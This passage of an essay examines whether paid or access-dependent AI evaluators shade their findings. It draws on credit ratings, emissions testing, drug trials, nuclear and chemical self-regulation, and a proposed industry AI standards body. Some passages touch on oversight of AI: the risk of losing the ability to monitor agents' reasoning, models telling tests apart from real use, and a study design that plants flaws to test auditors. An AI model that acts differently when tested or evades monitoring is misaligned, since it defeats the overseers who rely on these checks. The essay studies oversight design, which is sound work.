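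Higher ratings may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies became relatively better and quicker at predicting defaults once issuers paid them, and interprets the rise in S&P's ratings as a sign of better information. The rise was concentrated in high-fee bonds, which fits both explanations, since an agency might flatter its best customers, research them more thoroughly, or do both. Jiang and colleagues provide fairly strong evidence that the change in who paid raised the ratings, but weaker evidence that it made them worse.

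The case for blaming payment is stronger with the ratings given to mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled home loans into securities, often repackaged those into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and paid rating agencies to rate them. A bank could shop around for the rating it wanted. Moody's employees later testified that the company had pushed them to focus on revenue and market share.

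Honest mistakes could also have caused some of the damage, because an agency that misjudged the housing market would have rated the securities too highly whoever paid. But Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Griffin and Tang (2011) that compared two teams inside one agency. The team that monitored CDOs after their sale judged them more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them, and the gap predicted later downgrades. A mistake shared by the whole agency would not explain that gap. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

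Having investors pay for ratings instead can also create conflicts of interest. An investor who owns a bond would like it to have a high rating, while one who has bet against it would like a low one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that the client's position biases ratings, though less when the rated company has more sophisticated investors.

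AI evaluators funded by donations might have a similar problem. A foundation that gives money because it fears an AI catastrophe may prefer alarming findings, and an evaluator that needs its next grant would know that. The inequality also applies with a donor in place of the company.

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping by issuers inflates ratings but denies that ending the practice would be enough to make them accurate. An agency with no incentive to inflate ratings may still lack a reason to work hard. This is a good argument against relying on a pooled fund that pays every evaluator the same regardless of the quality of their work. Gujarat's re-checks and accuracy bonuses were meant to address the weak incentive to do careful work.

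### Choosing the most lenient garage

Vehicle-emissions tests suggest that competition between inspectors can make them more lenient. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed a larger share of vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed. Drivers want to pass, and they can easily leave a strict tester when it has many rivals nearby. Bennett and colleagues argue that the problem is greatest where rules restrict competition on price, because leniency is then one of the few things a tester can offer.

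These are associations, and areas with more testers may have cleaner cars. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* provides stronger evidence. When a state tightened its limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect. The testers had apparently found ways to get those vehicles under the new limit.

If AI companies choose their own auditors, having more auditors to choose from could also make inspections more lenient. But unlike a driver choosing where to have a car inspected, an AI company often wants the report to reassure the public, which gives it a reason to avoid auditors known to be lenient. How much this protects the public depends on whether outsiders can tell a lenient report from a strict one. Many bond investors trusted credit ratings that turned out to be much too high, even though they had money at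 stake and years of defaults to learn from.

### Favourable results from well-run trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. The 2017 version of Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

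The reviewers found no sign, on their standard checks for bias, that the sponsored trials were badly run. These trials did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But the sponsored trials' conclusions agreed less often with their results.

A company can also influence the result of a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or by measuring the outcome on which the drug is likely to do best. Favourable results could also have an innocent explanation, since companies may choose to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. The review can't fully separate these explanations. It rates the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low, but still concludes that there is an industry bias that the usual checks miss.

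An AI company can influence a report in the same way, by deciding what the evaluator examines, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face investigation. The company may benefit from the questions left out, even if every sentence in the report is true.

### Payment in AI: the FrontierMath benchmark

The clearest dispute about payment in AI so far concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems created by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems, when the previous best score was 2%. *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, an article in The Decoder, reported that Epoch had not initially disclosed OpenAI's funding of the benchmark because it had signed a non-disclosure agreement. More than 60 mathematicians had helped to write the problems. *FrontierMath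 was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claimed that the contractors among them still had not heard about the funding when OpenAI announced the score.

Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and owned them. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch held back. A company that has the answers to a test could train its model on them. It could also use the problems to choose between versions of the model, which is less blatant but would still inflate the final score.

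None of this shows that OpenAI did either, or that the score was wrong. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had reported it accurately. But The Decoder quotes him as saying Epoch couldn't vouch for the result until it had tested the model itself on the questions it was holding back. Epoch also admitted it had made mistakes in handling the matter. Because of the secrecy, mathematicians who might have refused to work on an OpenAI project had no chance to do so.

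### Access without payment

METR takes no money from AI companies but relies on them for access. If the value of future access replaces the fees in the inequality, an unpaid evaluator has the same incentive to soften its findings. The incentive may even be stronger, because an organisation set up to study the most advanced models has no substitute for a company that withdraws access. A pooled fund would not remove this incentive, since the company would still decide who sees its models.

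Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them. CalMatters, a nonprofit news outlet, quoted his remark when it reported that a state panel wanted California to consider having officials assign the auditors. His testimony is useful because he was describing a weakness in his own position, and because METR refuses company money, which makes the pressure hard to attribute to fees.

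Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, described something similar in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. She said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", and she wondered what they were avoiding saying. Her account is second-hand, and she had some interest in the answer because she had helped to pass California's new laws on AI auditors. She also mentioned contracts, so it is harder to tell whether the evaluators worried more about losing those or losing access.

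Neither of them named a finding that an evaluator had softened or left out. Evaluators can feel pressure without giving in to it, and the Hugging Face report contained plenty that embarrassed OpenAI. But if an evaluator decided not to ask for certain records for fear of annoying the company, readers could not tell from the published report.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees willing to explain what they know. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigation, and Balesni had worked on the company's response to the attack.

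The three called the official reasons pretexts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but had given him no details and nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said the company had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. By her account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had failed to get the IT department to remove that access.

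OpenAI said the three AI safety researchers it fired had each broken clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. In a statement printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), it described "a significant breach of trust" that the three had not mentioned in their public letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it generally keeps individual employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

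Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and employers sometimes have legitimate reasons to protect confidential information and keep quiet about a dismissal. But the effect on evaluators depends less on the true reason than on what the remaining employees believe. An engineer who thinks Korbak lost his job for talking to METR will be careful around METR, even if that is not why he lost it. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside organisations. They wrote that nobody should have to guess "where the shifting lines now are", in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

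Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it didn't. On 16 November, OpenAI named METR as one of its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Depending on what each assessment needs, the assessors can see some of the same internal material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code and unfinished versions of models.

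Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo disclosed that when its assessors are contacted by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, they must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

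The company reasonably wants to know where its secrets go. But an assessor most needs to hear from employees with bad news about a safety test, and they would have to share it with their employer's knowledge, soon after METR's main contact was dismissed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but thought it fell short of Altman's promise.

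### How a controlled test might work

The evidence about AI evaluators in these cases consists of testimony, individual disputes and the terms of agreements. It shows that evaluators have something to lose, but not whether their findings change as a result, because none of the cases compares the same evaluator under two arrangements, or paid and unpaid evaluators with equal access to the same model.

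Researchers could borrow a method from the Gujarat paper, which cites a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012). The person who hires an inspector secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI company could let an independent team plant known flaws in copies of a model. Several evaluators would then test the copies, some chosen and paid by the company and others assigned by a central body. A third group could work without pay but need the company's permission to return. If the evaluators who depended on the company found the flaws as often as the others but reported fewer of them, that would be direct evidence that they shaded their reports. Researchers would need to see the evaluators' notes as well as their reports to tell whether they had missed a flaw or left it out.

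Such a study would be difficult to run. Evaluators who knew about it would behave better than usual, and a planted flaw may be easier to recognise than a real one. The sample would also be small, because few companies build frontier models and few organisations can test them. The researchers in Gujarat had 473 plants and still could not randomise each of their four reforms separately. An AI study might therefore have to begin with many short tests of smaller models. These could show whether payment or the hope of future access affects what evaluators report, but they would reveal less about months of work inside a company, where an evaluator gets to know the staff and hopes to be invited back.

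## When have industry-funded safety bodies worked?

Nobody has yet run such a test on AI evaluators, but other industries have paid for their own safety bodies for decades. A few of these bodies seem to have made their industries safer. Another spent more than forty years helping cigarette companies cast doubt on the evidence that smoking kills.

### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and agreed to fund it through membership dues. Every US operator of a commercial reactor belongs to it. INPO's teams include staff on loan from other companies' plants. They visit each plant about every two years, watch the operators at work and grade the plant, but INPO can't fine anyone or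 close a reactor.

The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why companies listened to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Another serious accident could have turned the public against every plant in the country, so each company had a stake in how the worst plant performed. At a private yearly meeting, INPO told the assembled chief executives how the plants had scored, and nobody wanted to come last in front of his peers. The industry's insurer also took the grades into account.

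Peer pressure sometimes failed. For years INPO warned Philadelphia Electric about its Peach Bottom plant and got little response. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent Philadelphia Electric a letter blaming its top management, and the company's leading executives soon left. The episode suggests INPO had much more influence when the NRC was ready to act.

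The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and one or two by the early 1990s. It's hard to say how much of the drop came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its own rules in the same years and every plant joined INPO, so there are no non-member plants to compare. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential. Both INPO and the NRC missed the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football almost through the reactor's steel lid.

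### Air-pollution research with two funders

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) was founded in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the makers of cars and engines each pay about half of its core budget. HEI has no power over anyone, and its directors are independent of both funders. One committee chooses the studies and another reviews them, and HEI publishes the results whichever funder they favour.

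HEI's best-known work is a reanalysis of the Six Cities study, in which Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. They reported in 1993 that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. When the EPA used this research to justify limits on fine particles, industry groups demanded the raw data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so they asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis instead.

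HEI chose a team led by the statistician Daniel Krewski, which checked the data against the original records and repeated the calculations. In 2000 the team put the difference in death rates at 28%. It then analysed the data in many other ways and still found a link between pollution and death, though the link was stronger among less educated people.

Vehicle makers had helped pay for a finding that supported tighter limits on pollution, some of which comes from diesel engines. That is good evidence that HEI was independent in this case, although coal-burning power companies, which didn't share control of HEI, arguably had more to lose. The question also suited a reanalysis because the deaths had already happened, the records existed, and a second team could analyze the same data.

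### Chemical companies inside and outside the programme

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that its members had to adopt. Members paid for the programme, and the association could in theory expel any that ignored the codes.

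Not every chemical company belonged to the association, so researchers could compare members with non-members. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic emissions that plants had to report by law, adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. After the programme began, members cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements it calls for.

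Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar result in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), where they tried harder to separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion paper on industrial accidents from the same year, they found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of roughly two-thirds. The results may differ because an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, whereas few people notice whether emissions are slowly falling.

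### The Council for Tobacco Research

In January 1954 American cigarette companies took out advertisements in about 400 newspapers, promising to fund research into smoking and health. The organisation they created, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, spent hundreds of millions of dollars and had a board of outside scientists to advise on grants.

Many grants from the tobacco industry's Council for Tobacco Research paid for respectable biology that had little to do with whether cigarettes cause disease, while the companies cited the continuing research as proof that the question was still open. Company lawyers chose some other projects for use in court and before Congress. K. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed scientists with council grants for a paper published in 1991, and more than 90% of those who replied agreed that smoking is addictive and causes serious, often fatal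 diseases. The scientists were apparently honest about the science, but the companies used their work to mislead people.

The states' legal settlement with the tobacco industry closed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1998. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had run a decades-long fraud and that the council had been part of it. The evidence is unusually strong because litigation forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents.

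### Boeing's employees as the regulator's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets employees of some manufacturers do some of that work on its behalf. Boeing paid the employees who did this for the 737 MAX. The FAA kept the legal power to check their work, take tasks back or refuse to certify the aircraft.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA staff didn't know how much it had changed. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The House transportation committee's final report on the MAX (2020) described a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did work on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% of respondents had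 perceived undue pressure. Congress then gave the FAA more control over who does this work and restricted companies' interference with it.

Delegation had existed for decades, though, and US airlines went almost sixteen years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025. The MAX case isn't enough to condemn the whole practice, but it shows how a regulator with all the legal power it needed could approve a dangerous design because the company knew much more about it.

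### Drug companies' fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a public agency, but since 1992 drug companies have paid it fees to review their products. The fees now cover about two-thirds of the cost of its work on human drugs. In return, the FDA agrees to targets for review times, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years.

The fees paid for more reviewers and made the process faster. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Tomas Philipson and colleagues, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), estimated that earlier access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. On their most pessimistic assumptions, drugs the FDA approved in this period that later proved unsafe had caused the loss of 56,000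 years of life.

Daniel Carpenter, whose test for capture requires evidence that industry shifted policy, linked the FDA's review deadlines to drug safety problems. His paper with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline were more often withdrawn for safety reasons or given a severe new warning. FDA staff disputed the data. But Nicholas Downing and colleagues also found more safety problems after approvals close to a deadline in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), which examined 222 newer drugs.

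Both sides could be right, since faster reviews might save lives on balance even if some are too hasty. The deadline studies are also weak evidence about the effect of payment itself. A company pays the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and can't take its application to a more lenient agency. Industry is more likely to influence the FDA through the negotiations over targets.

### What the better cases have in common

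| Body | Who paid? | What could it do? | Who could act if it failed? | Evidence on its record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Nuclear operators | Inspect, grade and embarrass plants | The NRC, with inspectors at every plant | Fewer shutdowns, but no comparison group |
| HEI | The EPA and vehicle makers | Commission and publish research | The EPA, which set the limits | An unwelcome result for one funder |
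| Responsible Care | Chemical companies | Set codes and, in theory, expel members | The EPA, but only for breaches of the law | Members compared with non-members |
| Council for Tobacco Research | Cigarette companies | Fund research | No agency with power over cigarettes for most of its life | Internal documents and a court ruling |
| Boeing's inspectors | Boeing | Approve parts of a design for the FAA | The FAA, with incomplete information | Two crashes and official inquiries |
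| FDA drug review | Drug companies and taxpayers | Approve or refuse a drug | Congress | Conflicting studies |

Shared fate, which Rees stressed, doesn't fully explain the difference. Cigarette companies also had a shared fate, since proof that one brand caused cancer would have hurt them all. But their product was harmful in normal use, so protecting the industry meant hiding the truth. Nuclear operators could protect their industry by preventing accidents. Shared fate helps the public only if companies gain more from making the product safer than from making people believe it is safe.

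The source of funding doesn't neatly separate the safety bodies that worked from those that didn't. Industry fully funded both the successful Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the failed Council for Tobacco Research. Openness doesn't separate them either, because the Health Effects Institute (HEI) publishes its findings while INPO keeps its plant reports secret, and both worked. A lack of penalties could explain Responsible Care's poor pollution record, but HEI has produced reliable research without penalties.

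The success of industry-funded safety bodies may depend on a public authority that can find problems for itself and is willing to act on them. The NRC met both conditions at Peach Bottom. The FAA had the power to act but lacked the information. The EPA knew the emissions of Responsible Care members but had no duty to enforce the industry's codes. Even an authority with its own inspectors can miss a serious problem, as happened at Davis-Besse.

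Six cases can't establish when industry-funded safety bodies work, because there are so many possible explanations that almost any theory could fit them. The cases are also famous because they ended in scandal or apparent success, and bodies that made little difference get little attention. Only Responsible Care allows a good comparison between companies inside and outside the scheme, and even there the result depends on whether one measures pollution or accidents.

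### The brokers' regulator

AI companies have mostly looked to finance for a model. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry uses to set and enforce rules for its own members. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit, funded by members' fees, that licenses brokers, monitors markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. It can also inspect, discipline and expel firms.

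Expulsion from FINRA is a serious threat because US law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to be a member. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA. FINRA must submit new rules to the SEC, which usually asks for public comment before approving or rejecting them. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members. Some brokers still argue in court that FINRA's powers are unconstitutional.

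FINRA's record is mixed. It makes financial advisers' misconduct public, but many offenders stay in the industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used FINRA's database and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. About a third of those were repeat offenders. Roughly half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of these found another in the industry within a year. Nobody knows how brokers would have behaved under a purely public regulator. The SEC, a government agency, repeatedly failed to catch Bernard Madoff's fraud.

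### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The idea of a FINRA for AI spread quickly in 2026. Thomas (2026) proposed a federally supervised version in April. In June, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a framework for federal oversight, and Thomas says Google's adopted this structure. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, took up the idea in an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describe his proposal as a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, meaning that industry would pay and government would supervise.

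Companies would at first share new models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year. If the body found major risks in testing, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Nothing in the White House accord goes that far, but a company that shares its models voluntarily could presumably also decline to slow down.

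The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the order stalled, reportedly after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*). Zuckerberg had also reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find a consensus within the industry before the government got involved.

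The three companies decided to go ahead without government oversight, and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists its intended tasks:

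- support outside organisations that test models before release
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- define what the companies' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

The working group disagrees about whether SAFA should test models itself, alongside the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out how SAFA would enforce its standards. Meta and many open-source developers probably won't be in the first round of evaluations, though the standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would define that threshold, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could end up deciding when their competitors need a safety evaluation.

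The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both have relevant expertise. But METR is an assessor at OpenAI and might have to meet the auditor qualifications Barnes advised on, while Christiano would have ties to the standards body, OpenAI and OpenAI's government tester, CAISI. The companies had reportedly not approached everyone on their lists, so these problems may never arise.

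### The case for SAFA

An AI company that spends an extra month testing a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Each might accept the delay if the others did too. In April, Lawfare published a case for a self-regulatory organisation because AI risk is a collective action problem of this kind. A common standard could help, provided companies comply and their most important rivals join.

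Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, defends an industry body, citing speed, talent and distance from a politicised White House. The argument from speed is fairly persuasive, because a federal agency often needs more than a year to write a binding rule, and several generations of AI models can appear in that time. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) also supports a FINRA-style body because federal rulemaking is slow, though it notes that a year earlier the newspaper published an attack on self-regulatory organisations as unaccountable.

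ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that people in the industry doubt CAISI has the expertise and money to examine the most advanced systems. They have an interest in saying so, but SAFA could offer higher salaries than the government. Congress could also give CAISI more money, and it could make industry pay for public experts through fees like the FDA's.

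The argument for keeping safety testing away from politicians has become easier to make. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that warnings about AI safety were a "hoax", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A president with that view could press a federal tester to approve a model or to stop testing for risks he doesn't believe in. SAFA would be harder for him to influence, but it would have no equivalent of the NRC, the public regulator that could shut down a company that ignored INPO.

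### The case against

Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, states his conclusion in the title of his September 2026 Roosevelt Institute piece, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*. The SEC's experience with investment banks supports him. In 2004 it began supervising the largest American ones under a programme that they could choose to join or leave. By September 2008 Bear Stearns had needed a rescue and Lehman Brothers had collapsed. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work".

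SAFA would also be voluntary, and the companies would be copying FINRA without compulsory membership or SEC oversight, the two features that give it most of its power. Its supporters can reply that some common standards are better than none while Congress does nothing, which is true unless SAFA makes Congress less likely to act. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group founded by the same three companies and Microsoft, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to answer public concern.

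AI companies also compete more directly than the nuclear operators who founded INPO. Most electric utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they lost little by showing a neighbour how they ran a reactor. Elon Musk has proposed that AI companies test one another's models before release, which resembles INPO's use of staff from other plants. But OpenAI, for example, would have to show its unreleased work to the companies most eager to copy it, and those rivals would have a reason to exaggerate any fault they found.

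Cooperation between competitors may also violate antitrust law, which forbids them to collude. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption so that the companies can coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation.

Amodei, one of SAFA's planners, has moved towards binding law since September. In a second essay, published on 30 November, he suggested that Congress require audits and embedded evaluators and let the government block a model's training or release. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" because of its fixed costs for small companies. OpenAI's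 leaders published their own call for shared limits, also on 30 November.

Governments have begun to take on some of the same work. The federal task force on AI started work in October with a 120-day deadline and told companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On 18 November, California's governor released recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, should set the baseline standards. Under the recommendations, the state would also require independent testing and could order a shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

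If California or Congress adopted such rules, SAFA could still write the detailed tests, much as FINRA drafts rules for the SEC to approve. Without such rules, a company that disliked one of SAFA's standards could leave.

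## Which safety questions are matters of fact, and which are matters of value?

A law can force companies to follow a safety standard, but someone still has to decide what the standard should require. Part of that decision is factual, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request. Another part requires value judgements about what matters, how much, and for whom, which measurement alone can't settle. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether the two parts can be separated cleanly enough to leave the facts to scientists and the values to politicians.

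### Questions that science cannot answer

The physicist Alvin Weinberg ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American nuclear research centre. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), he called questions "trans-scientific" if people can put them to science but science can't answer them.

One of his examples was low-level radiation. Standard-setting bodies had accepted a yearly dose of about 170 millirems for part of the population. Experiments at high doses implied that 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, if the damage rose in proportion to the dose. Testing this directly would have taken about 8 billion mice at the usual 95% confidence level, and still 195 million at 60%.

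Very rare accidents raise a similar problem. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident by listing the ways the reactor might fail and combining the known failure rates of its parts. They might get a figure of one in 10 million per reactor per year, but they can't prove that the list is complete. Checking the figure by experience would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

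Weinberg also counted two other kinds of question as trans-scientific: what a particular person will do, which he thought too variable to predict with much precision, and what is valuable, such as which research deserves money. A letter to the journal that had published his essay, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed up questions science can never answer with questions it can't answer yet. The distinction is useful for AI. Researchers may one day find a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding an ability, but they will never be able to settle by measurement whether a company may risk strangers' lives to cure other people's diseases.

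AI evaluators face a version of the mouse problem. To show with 95% confidence that a model causes serious harm in fewer than one in 1,000 uses, a company would need about 3,000 test runs without a failure. To show a rate below one in a million, it would need about 3 million, and a model that failed once in a million uses would still cause about 1,000 serious harms in a billion uses. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model can't distinguish tests from real use.

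Weinberg wanted scientists to answer everything they could and then say plainly where their knowledge stopped. On supersonic airliners, he thought science had shown that more sunlight causes more skin cancer. How much the exhaust would thin the ozone layer was still partly an open question, and whether to build the aircraft was a political choice. He complained that in the bitter dispute over low-level radiation, neither side had been quite willing to admit that the question could not be resolved.

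### How sure is sure enough?

Weinberg's advice was to finish the science before turning to what it leaves open. Nearly twenty years earlier, the philosopher Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), had argued that scientists can't finish the science without making ethical choices. His argument has five steps:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
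2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. The job therefore includes value judgements.

Declaring that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison should require much better evidence than declaring that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. According to Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, the term "inductive risk" comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel. It refers to the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, and the seriousness of that risk depends on the harm each error would do.

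The same reasoning gives a rule for releasing an AI model. Suppose release brings a benefit *B* if all goes well and a loss *L* if it causes serious harm, while keeping the model back brings neither. If the probability of harm is *p*, release is worth it on average when:

*(1 − p) × B > p × L*

Rearranging this gives the highest probability of harm at which release still makes sense:

*p < B / (B + L)*

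Suppose evaluators measure the probability of harm at 0.5%, and everyone accepts the figure. People can still disagree about release if they weigh the loss against the benefit differently. Someone who thinks the loss would be 99 times as bad as the benefit would be good has a threshold of 1% and favours release. Someone who thinks the loss would be 999 times as bad has a threshold of 0.1% and opposes it.

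Research can narrow the disagreement, because part of *L* is factual. Epidemiologists can estimate how many people a pandemic would kill, and economists can estimate what a cyberattack would cost. But someone still has to weigh those deaths against earlier cures or cheaper software before either threshold means anything.

The formula also rests on the moral assumption that a large enough benefit to some people can make up for a loss to others. A hospital patient who objects to bearing a risk for someone else's benefit may reject the formula, whatever numbers go into it.

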